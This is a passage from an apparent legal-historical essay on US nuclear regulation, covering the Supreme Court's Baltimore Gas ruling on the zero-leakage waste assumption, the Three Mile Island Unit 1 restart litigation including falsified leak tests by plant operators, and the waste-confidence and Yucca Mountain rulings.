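Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling and accused his colleagues of taking "too hard a look". He argued that every forecast is uncertain and that it makes no sense to count uncertainty as a separate cost. The commissioners had decided only that leaving out repository leaks would not make the table as a whole much less cautious, and had never found that a repository could not leak.

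Wilkey also suggested that judges should give an agency's prediction the greater respect they owe to policy choices if the agency offers it as a judgment about risk and discloses its assumptions. They should examine the prediction closely if the agency presents it as fact and hides the assumptions. He drew on earlier D.C. Circuit rulings about "the frontiers of scientific knowledge", which did not require an agency to produce findings like those of a trial but did require adequate reasons and explanations.

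According to McChesney's *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (1983), the ruling cast doubt on some 90 licences and permits issued since 1974. The D.C. Circuit put its order on hold that September (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Licensing and Regulatory Policy and Procedures for Environmental Protection*, 1982), and the case went back to the Supreme Court.

### What O'Connor accepted

The Supreme Court reversed on 6 June 1983 by eight votes to none, with Justice Lewis Powell not participating. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, noted that no party seriously challenged the finding that there would probably be no release. NRDC had not attacked it, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it. Nobody claimed that the uncertainties were trivial or that a serious leak would do little harm. The justices therefore had to decide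 how a board should treat a forecast that was probably right but could lead to great harm if wrong.

O'Connor first asked whether the NRC had told the public about the uncertainties, and concluded that it had. The record held more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, 1,200 pages of oral hearings and three staff studies, but she cared far more that the commissioners had digested this material and explained in their published statement how water might get in. Residents who read the environmental statement for a new reactor nearby, however, would find only Table S-3 and a list of other documents. They had to search through those documents, much as the people of Midland had. At the argument, Justice John Paul Stevens told Strauss that an ordinary layman would learn more from Strauss's own explanation than from the table. O'Connor acknowledged in a footnote some concern about statements that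 lean too heavily on other documents. She did not strike down the rule for this, because the parties had not made it a separate issue and the NRC had proposed to add a plain narrative. The NRC had published a draft of it in March 1981 but still had not adopted it.

She then held that the NRC could settle the matter once for all reactors. Every plant would send its waste to the same repository, so separate boards would only hear the same evidence again. More persuasively, Strauss had argued that if each board weighed an uncertainty nobody could quantify, their decisions would be scattered, obscure and inscrutable. The commissioners had instead made one decision in public, and had promised to stop licensing reactors if they lost confidence that anyone could dispose of the waste safely. That promise is the best reply to Bazelon, because it means the risk could affect licences after all, though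 only by stopping all of them. The risk still made no difference to the decision on a single plant that was barely worth building.

O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that a significant risk must be able to influence the decision, but she read the commissioners as having found the uncertainty too small to change the outcome for any individual plant. That finding is hard to see in the passages she and Bazelon quoted. The commissioners wrote that they saw "no advantage" in having boards weigh the uncertainties repeatedly, and that it was reasonable to assume the more likely outcome. According to Bazelon, the NRC had even recognised that the uncertainties were relevant costs, particularly for a plant whose costs and benefits were nearly equal.

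The clearest support for O'Connor's reading came from Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who disliked the table. He wanted the NRC to ask directly whether it should license any reactors while the waste problem remained, instead of hiding a favourable answer behind a table of numbers. But he also thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would affect the decision on a particular plant, and he called the opposite view "naive". Commissioner Peter Bradford was also dissatisfied with the zero, but he accepted the salt repository as a responsible working assumption because the zero did not seem to affect how cautious the table was overall. The U.S. Supreme Court found both statements significant. If Gilinsky was right, the zero did no harm, but boards also had little reason to consult the table.

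### Three reasons for accepting a zero

O'Connor gave three reasons why the zero was not arbitrary. The first was its limited purpose. The NRC was not choosing a site or a method of disposal. It had opened a separate "waste confidence" proceeding to review whether safe disposal was likely, and a new Act of Congress had set a schedule for finding a repository. This explains why the staff could study one plausible design and ignore the rest, but it does less to explain the choice of zero over a small positive number. The table's purpose may have been limited, but it was to inform the decision that creates the waste, which already exists by the time somebody applies to open a repository.

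O'Connor also reasoned that the staff had overestimated releases before the repository closed. They assumed that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape, and she saw nothing unreasonable in letting that excess offset a possible later leak. Glaser, Buck and Briggs (1978) give some idea of the size of the excess in *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Hearing Board*. The staff had assumed that companies would reprocess fuel after 160 days, but in practice the fuel would wait five years or more. By then the iodine-131 would have decayed away and the ruthenium-106 would have fallen by a factor of about 30. For krypton-85 and tritium, by far the largest gas entries, the delay reduced releases by a factor of only about 1.3. A more realistic figure for the amount of fuel a reactor uses would reduce them by a further factor of 1.2.

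So the overestimate was real, but judging whether it was large enough would require comparing it with the expected harm from a leak, and neither O'Connor nor the passages she quoted gave a figure for that. The two harms also fall on different people. Krypton-85 loses half its radioactivity in about 11 years, so the gases mostly affect people alive at the time, while a leak might harm people thousands of years later. Still, the overestimate is a stronger reason than the others, since it at least explains why a zero in one row might not mislead a board about the total.

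O'Connor's last and most famous reason was that the NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". When judges review this kind of scientific judgment, rather than an ordinary factual finding, she wrote, they must generally be at their "most deferential".

The sentence had little bearing on this case, because it is about scientific predictions and no party seriously challenged the prediction. NRDC challenged the decision to keep the remaining doubt away from licensing boards, and O'Connor herself called the zero-release assumption "a policy judgment concerning one line in a conservative Table". Geologists know more than judges about how water moves through salt, but that expertise does not settle whether a board should hear about a small chance of disaster. The sentence is also qualified by the word "generally", and it follows a long discussion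 of whether the NRC had disclosed its doubts. In that context, it is close to Wilkey's view that an agency which discloses its assumptions earns more trust. A court that quotes it to excuse an agency from explaining itself is applying it to facts quite different from those of *Baltimore Gas*.

### When would the zero change a decision?

An example with invented numbers shows what divided the two courts. Suppose that a serious leak of one plant's waste would do $2 billion of harm, and that the table overstates the harm from early gas releases by $3 million. The table then understates the plant's total cost by $2 billion times the probability of a leak, minus $3 million. The assumption of zero leakage changes the decision when that amount is larger than the plant's margin, which is the excess of benefits over costs that the board calculates using the table.

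| Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Cost missing from the table | Plant with a $200 million margin | Plant with a $5 million margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | None; the table is $1 million too high | Still worth building | Still worth building |
| 1% | $20 million | $17 million | Still worth building | No longer worth building |
| 15% | $300 million | $297 million | No longer worth building | No longer worth building |

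Assuming zero leakage makes no difference for the plant with the large margin until the chance of a leak passes about 10%, but for the marginal plant the threshold is 0.4%. Gilinsky in effect said that real plants had large margins and that a leak was unlikely. Bazelon was concerned about the marginal plant, for which the commissioners had made no provision.

Nobody challenged the finding that the probabilities favour zero release, but that finding would hold at any chance of a leak below 50%. In the example, a 40% chance would make the expected harm $800 million, and neither plant would be worth building. The NRC's staff believed the real chance was far lower, and they may well have been right, but "tentative but favorable" usually describes weaker odds than a thousand to one.

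McChesney thought some readers would find the Court's deference troubling, and asked what an agency could not ignore if it could ignore this. But she found the decision hard to fault, because NEPA gives agencies considerable discretion over how much weight to give a risk. She suggested that if Congress wanted more, it could require agencies to consider uncertainties in proportion to the size of the danger. Her view seems fair, but it would be easier to accept if the commissioners had plainly stated the conclusion the Court upheld.

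### The benzene case

O'Connor cited two passages from *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene case, for the sentence about the frontiers of science. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The agency lost, and Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that it could not impose the new limit without first finding that workers faced a significant risk under the old one.

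The page that O'Connor cited from Stevens's opinion softens this by explaining what proof would suffice. Stevens wrote that courts should give the agency "some leeway" where its findings are on the frontiers of scientific knowledge, partly because its statute told it to use the best available evidence. The agency could rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". O'Connor also cited the dissent, in which Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that courts are poorly equipped to resolve such questions themselves but must still make sure that the agency has acted reasonably.

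The "some leeway" that Stevens allowed in the benzene case is much less than the deference of a court "at its most deferential". He would also let a regulator overstate a danger when the evidence runs out, whereas the NRC had assumed zero leakage, the lowest possible figure. O'Connor could answer that the NRC was still risking overprotection, because its table overestimated early releases and so erred on the side of caution as a whole. But then her sentence about the frontiers of science depends on that overestimate, since the benzene case gives it little support unless the total is cautious.

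### State Farm, eighteen days later

On 24 June 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision for poor reasoning. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Most manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could detach, and the agency no longer expected such belts to save many lives. Justice Byron White wrote that even if this was true, the agency could have required airbags. All nine justices agreed that it was arbitrary for the agency not to explain why it hadn't.

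The justices split five to four over the automatic seat belts. The majority thought the agency had not properly considered that a belt that fastens itself tends to stay fastened, because undoing it takes some effort. White, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that agencies have to act under uncertainty but said that merely reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" does not justify a decision. O'Connor joined the dissent on the belts.

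The Court applied the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test in both cases. The results differed mainly because of the agencies' explanations. The NRC had considered putting the uncertainties into the table, or letting boards weigh them, and had given reasons for refusing. The highway agency had given no reason for rejecting an airbags-only requirement. The subject also mattered. Judges wear seat belts and can form a view about whether people will bother to undo them, but they have no similar experience of salt beds. This familiarity probably made the majority in *State Farm* more confident, although it does not guarantee that a judge's prediction is better.

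The original table of 1974 would have been harder for the NRC to defend. The staff's survey supported most of its figures, but on buried waste the table rested almost entirely on Pittman's assurances, and an agency that offered so little support after *State Farm* would probably lose. O'Connor avoided the problem by reviewing only the final rule. She noted that the NRC had become "increasingly candid" over the years, and did not decide how courts should treat an agency that supplies an adequate explanation late. Much of the candour came after Bazelon's ruling of 1976, which led the NRC to order the study by Bishop and Miraglia. By the time the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, the agency had a record good enough to win.

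### How the forecast turned out

The commissioners had predicted that the government would find a suitable bed of salt and that the salt would hold the waste. The government has never used salt to dispose of waste from commercial reactors. The new Act required the Department of Energy to find a site and start collecting spent fuel by 31 January 1998. In 1986 the department's shortlist of three sites still included a salt bed in Deaf Smith County, Texas. The next year Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which is made of volcanic rock.

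The department applied for a licence in 2008, after long opposition from Nevada and lawsuits over the site's safety standards. In 2010 a new administration tried to withdraw the application. Congress stopped paying for the project, and in 2011 the NRC suspended the hearings. In its application, the department had forecast small doses to people living nearby over hundreds of thousands of years, rather than assuming zero release, and argued that the doses fell within the legal limits. This was the kind of estimate Bazelon had wanted boards to have, but the department could make it only because it had spent decades studying a specific mountain.

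The government did open a repository in salt for a different kind of waste, material contaminated with plutonium from making nuclear weapons. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico has taken this waste since 1999. It lies about 650 metres down in the Delaware Basin, the area for which the NRC's staff had calculated the odds of a fault. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium. Workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. A little radioactivity reached the surface, 22 workers received low internal doses, and the plant stopped taking waste for almost three years.

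The accident shows how narrow the zero-release assumption was, though it does not disprove it, because the assumption applied only after workers had sealed the repository and the salt itself did not fail. The staff had calculated the odds of meteorites and faults, but the release came from a change of packing material, the sort of trivial detail that Harvey Brooks had warned about in 1956. The plant also supports the staff's figure for drilling, which O'Connor left out when she listed their other odds. Oil companies drill heavily in the surrounding basin, and the Department of Energy's safety assessments treat future drilling as the main way buried waste could reach the surface.

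In *What Are We Going to Do with Spent Fuel?*, a conference talk, Gilinsky (1982) said that the storage pools at power plants were filling up and the spent fuel had nowhere else to go. As of 2026, the United States still has no permanent repository for it. Companies keep roughly 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel in pools and steel casks, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it.

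Bazelon thought the assumption of zero leakage concealed two problems, and only one of them, the lack of a repository, has materialised. It has been expensive, but the stored fuel has done little known harm to public health, so a realistic figure for delay probably would not have stopped many plants in 1983. The staff's assumptions about gases have also been cautious enough so far, since American companies never resumed commercial reprocessing and most of the early releases listed in the table did not happen. The assumption of zero leakage is still untested, because no country has yet sealed a repository full of spent fuel.

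## Three Mile Island (1979-1985): restarting the undamaged reactor

Early on 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station, on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, the operators misread their instruments, and about half of the core melted. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and many other residents left. Little radiation escaped. A presidential commission concluded that the accident's major health effect was on the mental health of local people and the plant's workers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982).

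The operator, Metropolitan Edison, had shut the neighbouring Unit 1 in February to refuel it. In July the NRC ordered the company to keep the reactor shut because the commissioners no longer had reasonable assurance that it could be run safely by the company. They announced a hearing on whether to allow a restart and invited arguments on whether the hearing should cover psychological distress.

People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of residents, replied with two contentions. It argued that a restart would severely distress people who already suffered from anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and who could not recover while the reactor might reopen. It also argued that a restart would damage the surrounding towns, because residents had lost confidence in local institutions and fear of another accident would keep away the doctors, teachers and businesses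 the towns needed.

The licensing board recommended hearing the evidence, partly because it might help the NRC find ways to reduce people's fears. In December 1980 the four sitting commissioners split two to two, which kept the evidence out, and each wrote an opinion. John Ahearne thought the best way to calm people was to make sure the plant was safe. Joseph Hendrie wrote that Congress had chosen nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". Gilinsky and Bradford, the two commissioners who had been unhappy with Table S-3, wanted to hear the residents. Bradford pointed out that no other agency had the authority to act on their distress. A fifth commissioner, Nunzio Palladino, joined the following year and voted to exclude the evidence without giving a reason.

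### Fear as an environmental effect

PANE went to the D.C. Circuit, which in January 1982 barred a restart until the NRC had studied the matter. The judges lifted that order in April because corroded steam generator tubes would keep the reactor shut anyway, and they published their opinions in May. Judge Wright, who had written *Calvert Cliffs*, reasoned that NEPA protects health, including psychological health. The NRC therefore had to decide whether the likely distress was significant enough to require a new environmental statement.

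Other courts had turned away people who objected under NEPA to a jail, a job-training centre or public housing in their neighbourhood. Wright thought those cases were about social and economic dislikes, whereas PANE alleged a medically recognised illness following a real accident. His order let the NRC choose how to study the question, and he said he would accept any reasonable answer, including that the effect was too small to matter.

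Judge Wilkey, who had dissented in the Table S-3 case a few weeks earlier, dissented again. He wrote that an agency would now have to assess how people perceived a project's risk, however mistaken they were, as well as the risk itself. He added that any interest group could in effect repeal an Act of Congress "if it could whip up sufficient hysteria".

Wilkey's argument about consistency was better. People who live near a prison may become ill with fear after a violent escape, and he saw no legal reason to count fear of a reactor but ignore fear of a prison. He argued that if one accident can make people ill, any reactor could, so the NRC would have to consider distress in every licensing case. Opponents of other plants had already begun to raise it. In North Carolina, a group at the state university complained that stress from a nearby reactor would detract from its members' studies. Wilkey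 also observed that about 150 coal miners died each year, and that closing a reactor shifted risk to them.

PANE had made the same claim under the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to protect "the health and safety of the public". Judge McGowan, who had sided with Wright on NEPA, sided with Wilkey on this claim. They held that the NRC could reasonably read the phrase as covering only the physical hazards of radiation. So the D.C. Circuit deferred to the NRC's reading of its own statute but not to its reading of NEPA. Brennan's opinion on the Detroit reactor and Wright's on Calvert Cliffs had followed much the same pattern. Nobody appealed the ruling on the Atomic Energy Act.

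### The causal test

In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (April 1983), decided seven weeks before *Baltimore Gas*, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the NEPA ruling. Rehnquist accepted that NEPA can cover effects on health, including psychological health, but he thought Wright's reasoning skipped a step. NEPA pursues human welfare by protecting the physical environment, so an effect counts only if it has "a reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in that environment. He compared this to proximate cause, the rule in injury cases that people are liable only for the fairly direct results of their acts.

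He gave two examples of harm that falls outside the statute. Strict federal rules might force hospitals to close and leave patients to die, but a change in the physical environment would not have caused those deaths. People elsewhere in the country might also become ill from worrying about relatives in Harrisburg, and although a restart would be one cause of their illness, it would be too remote a cause for the statute to cover.

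Rehnquist then applied the test to Unit 1. The NRC had considered the low-level radiation, warm water and fog that a restart would release, as well as the risk of an accident. But Rehnquist wrote that "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment", because a risk is by definition something that has not happened. PANE's members would become ill only because the restart created a risk and they perceived it. He found that these two steps made the causal chain too long, and concluded that NEPA does not require agencies to evaluate "the effects of risk qua risk", meaning risk as such.

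That phrase does not let an agency ignore accidents altogether, because a footnote calls the effects of an accident that actually happens "an entirely different case". The NRC still had to study what a meltdown would do to the people of Harrisburg, which could presumably include the trauma of living through one, but it didn't have to study the effects of years of dreading one. Regulators later stretched the causal test a good deal further by using it to argue that they need not study terrorist attacks on nuclear plants.

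Rehnquist interpreted NEPA for himself and did not defer to anyone's expertise, though courts and lawyers sometimes list the case among the victories for deference. There was little agency reasoning to defer to, since the commissioners had produced four separate opinions and no majority. The case defines what an agency has to study, while *Baltimore Gas* concerns how closely a court checks the agency's treatment of those subjects.

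### Can fear be separated from disagreement?

Rehnquist also gave a practical reason for leaving distress out. He could not see how an agency would distinguish between people who dislike a government decision so much that it makes them anxious, people who are anxious because they fear its effects, and people whose anxiety flows directly from the risk. He thought citizens who had lost a policy argument should continue it through the political process, and that NEPA was not meant to give them another chance to make it.

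Rehnquist is right that a doctor who finds severe anxiety in a patient cannot easily tell whether it led to the patient's views on nuclear power or came from them. But it is less clear why the NRC needed to know, since people made ill by a restart would be ill whatever their politics. PANE said that standardised tests could diagnose the condition, and several institutions, including the state health department and a local medical centre, had already studied the accident's psychological effects. Wilkey replied, fairly, that measuring the harm from a past accident is easier than predicting how much a restart would add.

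The motive behind the distress matters more because of the incentives created by counting distress as a harm. Opponents of a project would gain by being frightened, or by saying they are, and a community that stayed calm would get less protection. This incentive problem is the sensible part of Wilkey's remark about hysteria, and probably the best argument for the result. The argument is weaker against the limited study Wright ordered, which concerned people who had lived through an evacuation.

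An agency that counted only well-founded fears would have to decide which fears were well founded. In another footnote, Rehnquist noted that PANE's members thought a second accident much more likely than the NRC did. To decide whether they were being reasonable, the NRC would have had to judge its own credibility, because it would have compared their estimate with its own, which they had stopped trusting in March 1979.

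The causal test seems somewhat arbitrary. A cancer caused by radiation also comes at the end of a long chain, from the reactor through the release and the dose to the damaged cell. PANE's chain differs because it includes people's psychological reactions, but Brennan wrote in a short concurrence that psychological injury can count under NEPA. He contrasted PANE's claim with injury from the "direct sensory impact" of a physical change. On that view, a neighbour might have a claim if the noise of the cooling towers made her ill, but not if she fell ill because the towers reminded her of the accident.

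PANE's prediction of distress was at least partly right. Mary Amanda Dew and colleagues, psychiatric researchers who had been following mothers of young children near the plant, reported in 1987 that the mothers' symptoms rose after the restart and that a sizeable group had fairly serious distress. The most affected were mothers who had become depressed or anxious after the accident, or who had believed before the restart that they were in danger. These findings support both Wright's view that the illness was real and predictable and Rehnquist's view that beliefs about risk were part of the cause.

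### Leak tests and cheating

The residents' distrust of the company became a separate legal issue in the restart hearings. The commissioners had told the licensing board to examine whether Metropolitan Edison's managers were competent to run Unit 1. According to the Third Circuit's *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), the commissioners expected 60 days of hearings, but the board held 155. The record grew to more than 100,000 pages. The board found in the company's favour in August 1981, but reopened the hearing that October because operators had cheated on their licensing examinations.

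The more serious allegation was that operators at Unit 2 had manipulated leak tests before the accident. Every 72 hours they had to test how much water was leaking from the cooling system, and if the unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute, they had to shut the reactor down. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, told the NRC in May 1979 that he and his colleagues had repeated the test until they got a good result, sometimes by secretly adding water or hydrogen, and had thrown the bad results away. The NRC's staff later found that the leakage had been over the limit for the six days before the accident, so the reactor should not have been running on 28 March.

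The licensing board never heard evidence about the leak tests. The NRC's staff suspended its investigation in 1980 when the Justice Department began a criminal one, and discouraged the other parties from raising the subject. The board made its favourable finding "subject to" the outcome. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the tests and did not contest six more. That July the staff said it would probably have opposed a restart if it had known in 1981 about the company's conduct. It now supported a restart because a reorganised company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over the plant with largely new managers.

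The NRC's appeal board twice ordered further hearings on the company's integrity. In February 1985 the commissioners overruled it by three votes to two. They reasoned that the people responsible for the false tests no longer held important jobs at Unit 1, so the tests no longer mattered to its safety. They also barred Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from taking such jobs without permission. The main exception was Michael Ross, who ran operations at Unit 1 and had also held a licence at Unit 2. The NRC's investigators had cleared him.

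### The vote of May 1985

On 29 May the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart, subject to the 155 conditions that had by then come out of the hearings. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Pennsylvania's governor and both of its senators had urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to postpone the decision. Voters in three nearby counties had opposed a restart in 1982 referendums. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the majority called the referendums a valuable sign of public concern, but said that the NRC was not a legislature and had to decide on its own expert judgment.

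That is a correct reading of the Atomic Energy Act, but it meant that only Congress could help the residents. Rehnquist had told them to take their objections to the political process. They did, and persuaded most of the politicians who represented them, but the NRC said it could not act on political objections. Congress had no particular reason to pass a law about one reactor in Pennsylvania.

Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. He wrote that the NRC can inspect only a small part of what happens at a plant and has to rely on the company to report the rest truthfully. He saw a pattern in the false leak tests, the cheating and a false statement to the NRC about the accident. He complained that his colleagues had looked at each in isolation and treated "shuffling around individuals" as a solution. He also thought the pattern had continued under the new management. An engineer working on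 the clean-up of Unit 2 had reported safety violations there, and the Labor Department found that he had suffered retaliation for it.

Asselstine's point also affects the technical findings. An engineer's prediction that a reactor will run safely depends on somebody noticing and reporting any leak. If operators invent the figures, the prediction is much less reliable, even if the physics is good.

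### The Third Circuit

Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group from Harrisburg, challenged the decision within minutes of the vote. The state and other opponents also challenged it. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, halted the restart on 7 June while it considered the case. In August it ruled for the NRC, two to one.

Judge Walter Stapleton, writing for the majority, asked whether refusing another hearing was arbitrary or capricious. He accepted that the leak tests were a serious matter, but he found that the commissioners had asked the right question, which was whether the people responsible would be running Unit 1. They had used reliable information to answer it and had given their reasons. They had also opened a separate proceeding about the individuals involved. "As a reviewing court, we can ask nothing more", he wrote.

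Stapleton quoted *Baltimore Gas* on a different dispute. Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, a couple who had taken part in the hearings, had surveyed three areas near the plant and believed that the accident had released more radiation than the NRC acknowledged and had caused cancers. The NRC sent their first study to the federal Center for Disease Control, whose reviewers found that the interviews were unsystematic, the study had no comparison group, and the cancers had appeared too soon for radiation to have caused them. The Third Circuit held that the NRC's preference for the earlier studies was the kind of scientific judgment on which judges should be at their most deferential. O'Connor's sentence suits this dispute better than it suited her own case, because here the parties disagreed about the science and the NRC had asked outside experts to review the Aamodts' study.

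Judge Arlin Adams dissented. He would have allowed a restart only after a public hearing on the leak tests and on an inaccurate account of the accident that the company had given the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it amends a licence if an affected person asks for one. The majority said the NRC had merely lifted a suspension. Adams thought that 155 new conditions obviously amounted to an amendment, and pointed out that the NRC had written in its own brief that it had "amended the license". He criticized the NRC for first postponing the hearing and then deciding that it was unnecessary.

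Adams also denied that the NRC deserved special deference on whether managers were honest, which is not a scientific question. On such matters, he wrote, "courts would seem to have no less expertise than administrative agencies". Several operators had told investigators that Ross, a stickler for detail, must have known about the false tests. The majority noted that Ross had testified for several days, but apparently nobody had questioned him about the leak tests. In clearing the company's senior executives, the prosecutor said only that the evidence did not indicate their involvement. He made that statement when the company pleaded guilty, and it may have been part of a plea bargain.

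Adams seems right about expertise. Judges decide every day whether witnesses are telling the truth, and cross-examination is better suited to that than to testing a model of a salt bed. Stapleton's strongest point was that after six years the commissioners knew the company's staff far better than any judge did, and had to decide whether further delay was worth its cost, which the company put at $6.7 million a month for its customers. That is a reason to respect their choice of timing, but it does not explain why they could skip a hearing that their own staff had discouraged people from seeking earlier.

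In September the full court voted ten to two against rehearing the case, as the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd* reported, but kept the reactor shut for a few more days so that opponents could appeal. On 2 October the US Supreme Court declined to extend the delay in *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985); only Justice Brennan would have extended it. The operators started Unit 1 the next day, six and a half years after the accident at the neighbouring reactor.

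### Closure and reopening

Unit 1 then ran for 34 years without a serious accident. That is some evidence that the commissioners judged the new management correctly, although the conditions the opponents had helped shape may also have helped. Exelon, the owner at the time, closed Unit 1 in September 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas.

In 2024 Constellation, the company that had taken over Exelon's reactors, announced that it would reopen the plant as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer grid-connection rights from another plant to the site (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). At a public meeting in July, NRC officials said that the reactor was on course to produce electricity by the middle of 2027 (The Express,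 *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses*, 2026). In September the NRC and the Department of Energy finished their environmental review and found that a restart would have no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

Crane is one of three closed American plants whose owners are trying to revive them. Another is Palisades in Michigan, where opponents have gone to court. According to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it. Some of Crane's neighbours are afraid of the restart, as neighbours were in 1985. Under the 1983 ruling, the NRC did not have to consider their fear in its environmental review.

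## Yucca Mountain and spent-fuel storage (1979-2016): rulings against the regulators

The owners of the Vermont Yankee reactor were back in court in May 1979 because they had nowhere to send their spent fuel. The plant's storage pool was meant to cool the fuel for a while before it went to a reprocessing plant. But President Jimmy Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and a full pool would soon have forced the reactor to stop. The company asked the NRC to let it pack the fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) closer together so the pool could hold 2,000 instead of 600. Northern States Power made a similar request for its Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, to raise the limit from 198 assemblies to 687.

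A New England citizens' group and a Minnesota state agency objected that nobody knew when the fuel would leave. The plants' licences would expire between 2007 and 2009. If there was still no repository by then, the pools might become permanent waste stores on the banks of the Connecticut and the Mississippi. The NRC's staff had studied only the effects of the new racks. The agency's appeal board thought the objection relevant but considered the matter closed, because in 1977 the commissioners had refused an NRDC request to stop licensing reactors until they knew that disposal was safe, declaring "reasonable confidence" that it would be. The appeal board admitted that it might have reached a different answer on its own. Commissioner Bradford complained that no hearing had ever tested the commissioners' confidence.

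### From confidence to a formal finding

*State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Leventhal, 1979) gave the NRC most of what it wanted on procedure. The agency could decide the question of waste disposal for all plants at once, and after *Vermont Yankee* the D.C. Circuit would not require it to allow cross-examination. Leventhal accepted that the answer "can never rise above a prediction". But the commissioners had declared their confidence without first building a record, and they had said only that disposal would come in due course, while the opponents were asking whether it would come before the plants' licences ran out.

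The companies argued that Congress had let the NRC license reactors even though it knew the waste problem was unsolved. Leventhal answered that Congress had relied on the agency's assurances, so a court could ask what they were based on. He told the NRC to decide whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007-09 and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants. He left the two licence amendments in force, a remedy called remand without vacatur, because cancelling them would have shut the plants.

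The NRC lost because it had not properly made the forecast it relied on. *Baltimore Gas* came four years later, but it would probably not have helped the NRC, because O'Connor deferred in that case to a prediction that the commissioners had examined and explained in public.

NRDC read Leventhal's opinion as a reason to stop licensing. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected that reading in November 1979, and the agency opened the "waste confidence" proceeding that O'Connor later mentioned in *Baltimore Gas*. The proceeding ended in 1984 with five findings. The NRC found that safe disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible, that a repository would open by 2007-09 (the years Leventhal had asked about), and that companies would manage the waste safely until then. It also found that spent fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after the licence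 expired, and that more storage would be available if needed.

The NRC then built these findings into its environmental reviews for new reactors, licence renewals and separate storage facilities, and its regulations barred opponents from reopening them in individual cases. Every licence therefore rested partly on a forecast about a repository that the NRC did not control. The Department of Energy had to build it, Congress had to pay for it, and some state had to be persuaded or forced to accept it. A federal review group had warned in March 1979 that local resistance might be harder to overcome than the remaining technical problems. The NRC revised the forecast twice.

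| Year | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could stay safely at a plant after its licence expired |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007-09 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

### Ten thousand years or a million

From 1987 the forecast depended on Yucca Mountain. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told the EPA to write a radiation standard for the site "based upon and consistent with" the conclusions of the National Academy of Sciences, a society of scientists chartered by Congress to advise the government. The Academy reported in 1995 that the rock was stable enough for scientists to assess a repository's performance over about a million years, and that the highest doses might not reach people for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It found "no scientific basis" for ending the assessment at 10,000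 years and recommended assessing compliance with the standard at the time of greatest risk.

The EPA's 2001 rule limited the dose to a hypothetical neighbour to 15 millirem a year, somewhat more than a chest X-ray gives, but only for the first 10,000 years. The Department of Energy also had to calculate the peak dose after that, but no limit applied to it, so a repository whose canisters all failed in the year 20,000 could have met the standard. The EPA had serious reasons for the cutoff. It used the same period for other long-lived hazardous waste, it doubted that projections over hundreds of thousands of years were reliable enough to decide a licence, and it thought nobody could foresee how people would live by then. The Academy itself had acknowledged that choosing a period involved policy as well as science.

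In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the time limit. Judge David Tatel, who wrote this part of the joint opinion, applied *Chevron* and agreed that the phrase "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous, but found the EPA's reading unreasonable because the agency had chosen the limit that the Academy had rejected. He wrote that the reading could be acceptable only in a world where "based upon" means "in disregard of". If the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the standard for policy reasons, he wrote, "this might be a very different case". The court also struck down the NRC's matching limit and told the EPA either to follow the Academy or to ask Congress to change the law.

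Tatel never decided whether the EPA's scientific doubts about million-year models were justified. He did not need to, because Congress had chosen the Academy to advise on the science. For the same reason, the EPA could not rely on the deference O'Connor had shown to predictions within an agency's own special expertise.

The judges also kept closely to the statute when the nuclear industry's trade association challenged the EPA's separate limit for groundwater. The association pointed out that the Academy had sharply criticised the limit in a letter. The judges upheld the limit anyway, because Congress had bound the EPA to the Academy's formal report, which came before the letter and made no recommendation about groundwater. If the judges had been trying to settle the science, they would have had to take the letter more seriously.

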